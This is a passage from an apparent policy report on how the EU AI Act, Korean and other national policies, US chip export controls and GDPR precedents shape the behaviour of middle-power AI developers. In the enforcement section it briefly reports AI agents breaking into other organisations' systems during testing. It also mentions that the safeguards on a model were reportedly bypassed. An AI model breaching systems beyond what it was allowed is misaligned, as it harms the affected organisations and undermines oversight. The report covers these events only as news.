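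Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers during an inquiry, or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering a provider to change or withdraw a model, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A cooperative developer therefore has a good chance to settle before the Commission orders anything.

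### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. Mätzler thinks the requests show that the office now expects providers to have checked which tier they are in, drafted their documents and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to complying with these rules, or found another way to comply.

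According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the European Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It also asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal requests. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

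The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the request letters as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Cornelißen adds that they went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, so a letter may show only that a company lacked such contact.

In the autumn the Commission focused on two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the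 Commission's reach. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", as Cornelißen reports. But in November campaign groups were still urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removals from the market and fines.

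A middle-power developer is much more likely to receive a letter from the AI Office than a fine. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can hardly test every model on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already taking up some of the AI Office's attention, but sending a letter takes far less work than testing a model.

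The chance also depends on which duty the developer neglects. Anyone can search online for a training-content summary, as the AI Accountability Lab did. Training compute is harder to check, so a developer that declared 9×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.1×10^25 could avoid the safety duties with little risk of outsiders noticing. In their letter, which Uuk also summarises, the campaign groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such declarations. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model, so an employee or customer might still reveal a false figure.

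### Whether the Commission has questioned a middle-power developer

The Commission has not published the names of the companies it wrote to. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Asian recipients could include developers in South Korea, Japan, India or Singapore, but they could also all be Chinese. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although several others had recently released models.

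Cohere has the most visible reason to expect a request. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists its model North Mini Code 1.0 among those that need a summary and appear not to have one, the situation Virkkunen described. The listing does not show that Cohere received a request or broke the law. The lab calls its analysis preliminary and found many existing summaries very hard to locate, and the same list includes models from Google, Amazon and IBM. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026), which is responsible for Apertus, had less reason to worry about a request because it had a summary for Apertus 1.5 in place by 17 July.

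### Pressure from European customers

A developer that never hears from the AI Office may still hear about the Act from a customer. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, studied how this could happen to banks, financial technology firms and other technology companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They separate four kinds of exposure:

- Legal: the Act itself applies to the organisation, for example because a lender in the EU relies on a credit score that its system produced in Lagos.
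- Contractual: a European customer or parent company writes requirements into a contract, such as audit rights or a duty to report incidents.
- Market access: the organisation has to supply evidence about its AI in order to win or keep European business.
- Supervisory or reputational: regulators, investors or customers become concerned about its use of AI, even if it is unclear whether the Act applies.

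Okoro and Radeljić analysed the Act and public documents, then applied the same business scenarios to all four countries. In one, an African firm sells software to a bank in the EU. The Act generally treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but fraud-detection software does not fall into that category. In either case, the bank may ask for test results, known limitations and notice of changes, because it has its own duties under EU financial rules. In another scenario, an African bank buys a system from a European vendor and uses it only in Africa. That use alone does not bring the bank under the Act, but the vendor may still pass on restrictions and monitoring requirements.

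They found that customers can demand more in contracts than the law requires. A supplier should therefore ask whether each demand comes from the Act or from the customer's own policy, and negotiate over demands that come only from the policy. They also found that holding the evidence matters as much as having good policies. For example, a well-run bank may be unable to show how its system works because the vendor has the test records. The four countries' existing rules on data protection and finance help companies prepare, but they do not determine who counts as a provider or which systems are high-risk under the Act.

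The study shows how customer pressure could work but doesn't measure how common it is. Okoro and Radeljić did no interviews and saw no confidential contracts or company records. They also treat the high-risk rules as having applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, so some of the demands they describe may come later than they suggest. The organizations they study mostly buy or apply AI, while the developers in Seoul, Abu Dhabi and Toronto build the models.

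The mechanism should still affect model developers, perhaps more strongly, because they hold the evidence that everyone further down the supply chain needs. Suppose a German insurer wants to build a high-risk application on Upstage's Solar. Even if Solar's licence exempted Upstage from the duty to give technical information to companies that build on the model, the insurer could refuse to buy support or hosting without that information. To make the sale, Upstage would then produce much the same documents as a developer without the exemption.

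## Pressure from home governments and from suppliers of chips and models

Most middle-power developers rely on their own government for money or computing time, and on American companies for processors, cloud services and access to the strongest models. Both can attach conditions. A government or chip supplier can also prevent a developer from training a model at all, while a European customer can only refuse to buy it. A developer may therefore appear to be responding to the AI Act when it is actually doing what a ministry in Seoul or an export official in Washington wanted.

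### How South Korea judges its national models

The Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project is the Korean contest that eliminated Naver and Motif. The state pays for chips, data and engineering, according to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG remain. 박 (2026) reports in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* that the government will choose the final two early in 2027.

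Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that each team's allocation is growing from 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000. A ministry official put the cost of renting them for six months at about 40 billion won per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. That is somewhat over €20 million, so for at least those six months, a Korean start-up would lose more if the ministry withdrew the chips than if the EU imposed the largest fine it could on a start-up.

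In the second round, the judges awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert panel's assessment and 25 for users' opinions. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full results.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
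| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Safety counted for little in the scoring and had no published weight of its own in either round. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis index, which covers knowledge, reasoning and coding. The other 15 came from a National Information Society Agency test that combined general performance with safety and reliability in Korean. In the first round, the agency, a public body, assessed safety with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, as Digital Today reports, but its whole test was worth only 10 points.

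Motif earned 11.9 points on the Artificial Analysis part and 24.6 on benchmarks overall, so it must have earned 12.7 of the agency's 15 points. A better safety score in the agency's part could not have saved Motif, because even a perfect 15 would have brought its total to only 68.1, below LG's 69.0.

The ministry was much stricter about independence. A team could use open-source components, but it had to start from blank weights and train the model itself, and no outsider could control how the model was used. Naver scored high enough to pass the first round, but the ministry eliminated it because its model failed the independence test. The published criteria did not disqualify teams for a safety failure.

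The government also favoured openness. When it chose the first five teams in August 2025, it gave good marks for plans to release models openly, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. This gives Korean developers a domestic reason to publish their weights under a permissive licence, as LG did with K-EXAONE 2.0, so an open release is not in itself evidence that a developer wants the AI Act's open-source exemption.

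The size of the chip allocation also affects which foreign rules apply to a team. A team that used all 1,000 chips on one model for the full six months, at the 24 percent efficiency estimated for A.X K2, would perform about 8.5×10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold for safety duties. It could cross the threshold by renting more chips, using faster 8-bit arithmetic or continuing to train an earlier model.

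### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, follows the outline of the EU's law. It imposes extra duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and medical care, requires labels on AI-generated content, and sets safety duties for models trained with a great deal of computing power. But it is much milder. The safety duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and the largest fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

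SK Telecom would need nearly 60 times the compute it used for A.X K2 to reach the Korean threshold. For now, the safety duties can apply only to foreign companies, mainly the leading American ones. Korean developers will probably cross the European threshold years before the Korean one.

South Korea requires a foreign company to appoint a local representative only if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The EU has no such minimum for providers of general-purpose models, so a small Japanese developer that releases one under a proprietary licence could need a representative in Europe but not in South Korea.

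Even this mild law alarmed Korean start-ups. In December 2025 the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 of them and found that only about 2 percent had a proper compliance plan. Nearly half did not know what the law required, and about as many knew but had not prepared enough. People in the industry also told Korean reporters that some start-ups were thinking of launching in Japan first. This is weak evidence that the law drives companies abroad, because the survey measured readiness rather than departures, and the start-ups considering Japan may not launch there.

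### Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Canada

The other four governments spend money on AI but ask even less of model developers.

| Country | What the state pays for | What it requires of model developers | Relation to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Chips, data and engineering for chosen teams | Labels, duties for sensitive uses, safety duties above 10^26 FLOP | Copies the outline and softens it |
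| Japan | Computing time and Japanese-language models | Cooperation with government policy, with no fines | Largely ignores it |
| India | Cheap chips and models for Indian languages | Existing laws; the AI guidelines are voluntary | Declines to copy it |
| UAE | Data centres and state-backed laboratories | No general AI law | Ignores it |
| Canada | Public supercomputers and help with computing costs | No general AI law | Drafted a milder version, which lapsed |

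Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the Act does not let them fine anyone. Japanese law therefore gives Sakana AI little reason to write the documents that the EU's AI Act requires. Chatham House presents Japan as an example of hedging, since the country buys chips and cloud services from American companies while investing in Japanese-language models for its own government.

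India's electronics and IT ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that recommend using existing laws and voluntary commitments instead of a new AI statute. The government's main influence on developers comes from its IndiaAI Mission, which rents out chips below the market price and gave Sarvam the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s to build a national model. Chatham House finds that India's strategy is mostly about public services, such as healthcare, agriculture and support for many languages. A developer that wants more of this help needs a model that works well in Tamil or Bengali, and publishing a European training-content summary would not help it much.

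The UAE has less need for a statute because the state has such close ties to its developers. The Abu Dhabi government runs TII, and the president's brother chairs G42. Chatham House reports that the country has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure and chosen to align with the United States. The government can tell its developers privately what it wants, so it may have made demands without publishing a rule.

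Canada came closest to having a law like the EU's. Bill C-27 would have put duties on "high-impact" AI systems, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so Cohere faces stricter duties in Germany than in Toronto. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that wants stricter regulation, partly blames the bill's failure on a consultation dominated by industry. It also cites 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about digital rules in more than 40 countries, with Canada among the main targets. If those complaints influence governments, American suppliers affect middle-power developers through the laws of the developers' home countries as well as through contracts. The Canadian government also pays for public supercomputers and has a fund to help companies with computing costs.

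None of the five countries requires every model provider to publish a summary of its training data, so a summary from SK Telecom or Cohere would be fairly good evidence of the AI Act's influence. A safety test is harder to interpret, because a Korean team might run one to gain a point in the national contest.

### Conditions on American chips

Nearly all of these developers train on Nvidia chips, and American export law can apply to those chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which buyers need a licence. It can refuse a licence or grant it on conditions, such as regular reports on where the chips are and who uses them.

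The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip export rules in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also need a licence to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. An American company's data centre in Singapore is exempt, although the exporter must report the transaction. A Singaporean developer with its own data centre has no such exemption.

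BIS (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using remote access to evade existing restrictions on sensitive American technology. This aim does not concern how the customer's own models behave. A developer in Singapore could still need a licence after testing its model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, while an American company also in Singapore could be exempt without doing any tests.

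### G42's bargain with Microsoft and Washington

G42 is the clearest case of a middle-power company that changed its behavior to satisfy a supplier. The Abu Dhabi group used to work with Chinese companies, and American officials feared it could pass technology to China. In late 2023 its chief executive said G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment fund then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

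In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed what they called a binding assurance agreement to develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly, drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. The companies did not publish the full text of the agreement.

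G42's reward was access to chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided that it met security and reporting requirements. That is nearly 70 times as many chips as SK Telecom planned to use for A.X K2, and each is somewhat more powerful. Even at the speed and efficiency estimated for SK Telecom's chips, a 70-day training run using all 35,000 would perform about 1.1×10^26 operations, eleven times the EU's threshold for safety duties. G42 will probably rent out much of this capacity, and a cluster that large would lose some efficiency, but the licence still lets the Emirati company buy enough computing power to train a model covered by the EU's strictest rules.

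In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its terms by letting G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without individual licences. But the official text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), requires both to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Otherwise, their approval expires automatically, according to the law firm Steptoe. Egan, Leiter and colleagues write in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) that the exemption does not override restrictions on particular end uses and users.

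An outsider can check only some of what G42 has promised.

| Promise or condition | Who can enforce it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Chinese equipment | Microsoft and the US government | Very little without access to the data centres |
| Keep chips from unauthorised users | The US government | Very little, because compliance reports are not public |
| Develop and deploy AI responsibly | Microsoft | Only what G42 publishes, such as its safety framework |
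| Become an American company by April 2027 | The US government | Company records and BIS notices |

The condition about the company's nationality is the easiest to check, while the one closest to AI safety, "responsible" development, is the vaguest. It could cover tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or it could mean a general policy on fairness and privacy. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders can't tell which tests, if any, Microsoft could demand.

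The July rule also shows that the result depended little on G42's own conduct. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with and investments in the United States, and its export controls. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) reports that earlier licences for G42 were contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule would end that debate inside the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that an Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also warned that technology might still reach China.

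### Losing access to the best models

In 2026 the United States also began to control who could use its most capable models. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations. ORF Middle East reports that the White House blocked a plan to extend access to 120 organisations, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank about the threat from such models. In Singapore, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not count on early access to later models.

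The Commerce Department went further on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models. According to DW, the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

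The stated reason for the order was officials' belief that somebody had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with malicious requests. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again after about two weeks, and that Fable soon returned worldwide. In the same period, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

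Close allies had no guarantee of access either. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes frustration in Europe that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable of hacking. In late September the White House, which wanted to test American models first, asked American developers to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models for safety testing. It reversed the request in October, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic had limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

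### Whether to build or import

Researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty five days after the June order. Their memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, reports that people abroad were more worried about an American "kill switch" than about Fable's dangerous abilities, and that the episode strengthened the case for domestic AI. Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026) also describes American allies speeding up their AI sovereignty plans. The episode made South Korea's contest look more farsighted, because it already required freedom from outside control.

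A domestic model is only a partial substitute for a foreign one. Even the best Korean models are well behind the leaders, and a bank that needs the best available model to find flaws in its software may gain little from using one. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers cannot reach the frontier and should secure imports instead. Leicht especially worries that governments will push businesses to use inferior domestic models, and that reassuring progress reports from a national champion will delay a change of plan until the money is spent.

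Leicht describes three dangers for countries that import AI. A supplier may raise its prices, which a country can resist by keeping several suppliers. It may ration computing power when demand in its own country is high, which is harder to avoid because AI services cannot be stockpiled. It may also cut the country off completely, and for that case Leicht recommends secure domestic computing for the most sensitive uses and a weaker developer, at home or in an allied country, as a fallback.

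Leicht thinks a complete cut-off would do lasting damage to the exporter's credibility. The June order was brief and also hit American customers, so it was hardly an attempt to coerce other countries. But it showed that a cut-off could happen overnight, for reasons no importer could influence. On this argument, Upstage or Cohere is worth supporting as insurance even if it never catches up.

This insurance is limited because a Korean model trained on Nvidia chips still depends on American exports. The Korean judges praised Upstage for working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, to reduce its reliance on foreign hardware. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, nobody can switch the model off. Chinese open-weight models are another alternative to American ones. ORF Middle East notes that DeepSeek released its V4 models in April at about a seventh of the price of a leading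 American model, and that US government evaluators put them about eight months behind the frontier. The US government therefore has much more leverage over middle-power developers through chips than through models.

### Do suppliers export standards better than the EU does?

Chatham House warns that a country that ties itself to one superpower may have to adopt that superpower's standards, regulations and values. G42's record suggests that such dependence can work much faster than the Brussels effect. G42 gave up Chinese hardware and investments and faces a deadline to become American, while the AI Office had only just begun sending letters by the end of August 2026. A chip supplier also acts before a model exists, whereas the Commission usually has to wait until a developer places one on the EU market.

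Suppliers can also pass their conditions on to their customers. If the US government restricted a model again, companies that had built it into their products might have to control which employees and customers could use it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. For example, a Korean company that sold an assistant based on an American model might have to check users' nationalities to comply with a US rule.

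US export conditions mostly concern who may have the technology. When a company in the UAE asks for access to chips, BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, and the applicant's ability and record in complying with export rules. The official criteria do not include whether the applicant tests its models for dangerous capabilities or reports serious incidents, both of which are safety duties under the AI Act. A developer could therefore meet all of BIS's conditions and still have almost no evidence of compliance with the Act to give the AI Office.

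The two sets of demands overlap on security. A data centre that is secure enough for an American licence would probably meet part of the AI Act's duty to protect systemic-risk models from attack. In response to the June episode, Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test new models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale is so far a plan among American companies, but if American cloud companies later applied it to other developers' models, it could become a safety standard in practice for start-ups in Tokyo or Toronto.

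American conditions also change too quickly to be a dependable standard. In the second half of 2026, Washington relaxed its chip rules for the UAE, tightened them for Singapore, and restricted and then restored Britain's early access to models. The Stanford and Carnegie memo considers a more deliberate bargain, in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. It finds that many governments do not trust American assurances, that only countries with something to offer could negotiate good terms, and that warnings about catastrophic risk mean little in countries concerned mainly about jobs and dependence on foreign companies.

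On this evidence, suppliers have more power over these developers than the EU does, but they have mostly used it to control where technology goes. The reply to Chatham House's warning is therefore largely right about safety testing, but less so about protecting models from theft. Supplier power also makes a voluntary safety document from a company such as G42 harder to interpret, because the company may be trying to reassure an American supplier even though no published licence condition requires it to.

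## What companies did when the GDPR arrived

The closest precedent for the AI Act is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and which took effect on 25 May 2018. Like the AI Act, it applies to foreign companies. A company in Seoul must comply if it deliberately offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors what they do there. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more, which is somewhat higher than the AI Act's limit for model providers. Companies had two years to prepare, and researchers have since measured what they did.

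Most of the companies in the GDPR studies run websites or develop apps, and many are American, so their behavior applies to a Korean or Canadian AI developer only by analogy. It is still a useful starting point for predicting how such a developer would respond to foreign safety rules.

### Apps that disappeared and news sites that blocked Europe

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest estimate of exit. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Until late 2017, about 100,000 apps disappeared in a typical quarter. About 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year the store lost 1.4 million apps, some 1.1 million more than usual, and the number available fell by about a third. New arrivals fell by 47 percent.

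The apps that left had few users and together made up about 3 percent of the market. The GDPR seems to have played some part in their departure. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, 29.7 percent disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of other apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

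Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They tried using apps from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan as one. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent across the other six countries. They conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but the figures would be similar if something else had caused most of the disappearances.

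A response from the University of Oxford (2022) made this objection to an early version of the paper. It argued that the estimate was probably too high because the study lacked a control group and a key variable, and that other changes in the Play Store might explain the departures better. In 2017, Google had removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its rules. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's campaigns against intrusive apps came well before or well after May 2018, and that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. The comparison with Apple is good evidence about new apps, but it doesn't cover departures.

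The apps that left the German version of the store also left versions for countries outside the EU, so even if the GDPR caused most of the departures, developers were not withdrawing from Europe alone. A Korean developer that wanted only to avoid European law would have had good reason to keep its app available in Korea. The pattern fits developers giving up on neglected apps altogether, and the apps that left had received far fewer updates than those that stayed.

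American news sites are a clearer case of companies avoiding Europe and carrying on elsewhere. In May 2018 several of them, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, began blocking readers in the EU. *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) notes that Europe was probably not an important market for most of the companies that did this, and that some were still blocking Europeans three years later. A Chicago newspaper earns very little from European readers, so even a modest compliance bill can exceed that revenue.

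### Websites that the law did not cover

To isolate the Brussels effect, a researcher has to study companies that the GDPR doesn't bind. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) looked for such companies among 110,706 websites.

When a web page loads, it usually contacts other companies' servers, which supply advertisements, count visitors or play videos. Each contact can pass on data about the visitor. Roughly every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018, Peukert and colleagues counted how many outside domains each site contacted and how many of those responded with a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later. They grouped the sites by the location of the owner and of the audience, and estimated the sudden change in each group's counts when the GDPR took effect.

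| Location of website | Location of audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites with no legal duty therefore changed too, as Bradford's theory predicts, but not by much. Each had contacted about 15 outside domains, so a fall of 2.2 percent means one domain fewer for every three websites. The effect also faded. By November 2018 these sites were contacting considerably more domains than before the GDPR, because the long upward trend had resumed. Their cookie use had returned to its old level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, around the time the Safari and Firefox browsers began to block tracking cookies.

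Caution may also explain some of that 2.2 percent. Peukert and colleagues identified European audiences by web address, language and traffic rankings, so an English-language site with a few European visitors could have been placed in the last row of the table. Its owner might well have worried that the GDPR applied, since nobody was sure in 2018 how regulators would decide whether a foreign site was targeting Europeans.

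Smaller sites made most of the changes. The sample included 599 of the world's thousand most popular sites, and these barely changed, which fits poorly with a theory about large multinational companies.

Later research compares what visitors in different places receive and finds a clearer difference between the EU and elsewhere. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) estimates that the GDPR removed about four trackers from a publisher's site, or about three when comparing EU users on EU sites with American users on sites outside the EU. Neither comparison would have shown much difference if the law had reduced tracking for everyone. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular sites as seen from several countries. The sites made 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain than from countries outside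 the EU. Only 28 percent of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country. The paper calls the result a "Brussels shield" because the law protects people in the EU without doing much for anyone else.

The GDPR also changed which companies supplied the trackers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed the most popular sites in each country. Peukert and colleagues report that this study found a 15 percent fall in requests to outside companies and a 17 percent rise in concentration among those companies. Their own estimate of the rise in concentration is only 1.7 percent, from about 951 to 967 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. Their sample contains many more small sites, which may explain part of the gap.

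Nearly all of their increase came from Google. It also lost customers, but proportionally fewer than its competitors did, so its market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from just under 30 percent. A website owner who wants fewer suppliers, and worries about sharing liability for what they do, has some reason to keep the largest. European businesses choosing an AI supplier could reason the same way, which would hurt Upstage more than OpenAI.

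### One privacy policy, two sets of rights

Privacy policies seem at first to show a much stronger Brussels effect. In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) compared the policies on companies' American and European websites and found that 75 percent of the companies used the same policy on both. They think this is consistent with companies wanting to avoid the cost of running two standards.

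Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most popular in the United States and were run from outside the EU. Half of the 357 rewrote at least a tenth of their policy between April and July 2018, so they had clearly noticed the GDPR. But their policies grew by only 17 percent on average, while those of the European sites grew by 60 percent.

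Frankenreiter then scored 150 of the American policies on nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data erased. He gave each policy one score for its treatment of European users and another for its treatment of Americans.

| Result in October 2018, 150 policies | For users in the EU | For users in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of requirements met, out of nine | 2.98 | 1.23 |
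| Policies that met more than half | 52 (34.7%) | 10 (6.7%) |

After the GDPR took effect, Pinterest showed all its users the same policy, but that policy introduced the rights to see, correct and delete data with the words "If you're an EEA user" (the EEA is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Airbnb at first offered erasure to all its users, then changed its policy in January 2019 to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Fewer than one in five of the American sites revised their policies as heavily as Google and Facebook, which people often cite as proof of the Brussels effect.

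Frankenreiter also tested whether cost explains why some companies gave all users the same rights. If it does, uniform rights should be most common at companies with a large share of European users, and at small companies that can't afford two systems. Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, he found no reliable link between uniform rights and the share of European users, and larger sites were more likely to offer uniform rights. The pattern was most pronounced at dating and adult sites. In his model, a dating site had an 81 percent chance of offering uniform rights, compared with 24 percent for an online shop of the same size. People who use a dating site care a lot about who sees their data, so the site has a commercial reason to promise privacy to all of them.

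The sample of 70 sites is small, and the comparison by industry uses even fewer. Still, this is the only direct test here of the central mechanism in Bradford's theory, and the results fit the theory poorly.

### Canadians who asked for their data

To test whether companies kept the promises in their privacy policies, Mahieu and colleagues had volunteers in Canada and the EU write to 35 airlines and social media companies in 2018 and ask for the personal data the companies held about them. Canada suited the test because its own law had given people this right since 2001 and hadn't changed, so Canadian law could not explain any improvement in the companies' responses.

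Mahieu and colleagues compared the 2018 answers with those from similar studies in 2013. Social media companies gave helpful answers to one of 11 Canadian requests in 2013 and to five of 21 in 2018. For European requests to such companies, the share of helpful answers rose from 18 to 29 percent. Mahieu and colleagues also analysed all 124 requests together, using a statistical model that controlled for the industry, the company's location and the volunteer's persistence. The odds of a helpful answer rose by an estimated 150 percent where EU law applied and by 137 percent where it did not. A 137 percent rise in the odds would raise a 27 percent chance of a helpful answer to about 47 percent.

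With so few requests, the estimate is very uncertain. The modelled probability of any improvement outside EU law was 82 percent, and the 2013 data for Canada included no airlines. The direct comparison in 2018 is more persuasive. Twenty companies received requests from both a European and a Canadian, and 12 of them sent both the same or nearly the same answer. Of the other eight, four treated the European better and four treated the Canadian better. The differences seemed to depend on which employee handled the letter.

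The right to see one's data was almost the same before and after the GDPR, in both Europe and Canada, but the risk of a large fine had increased. Mahieu and colleagues therefore think that companies improved because they expected strict enforcement. That expectation may have weakened later, since they cite another study in which companies answered requests for personal data better in March 2018 than in 2016 or 2019.

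The GDPR also had little effect on some companies. The poorest answers came from companies in Asian countries whose data protection law the EU had not recognised, and five of eight requests to them got no reply. Turkish Airlines wrote that it could not share such information without an order from an official institution. A customer service agent at China Southern did not seem to understand the request. These companies fly to Europe and came under the GDPR, at least for European passengers, but having a legal duty and doing business in Europe were not enough to make them comply.

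### Why the studies disagree

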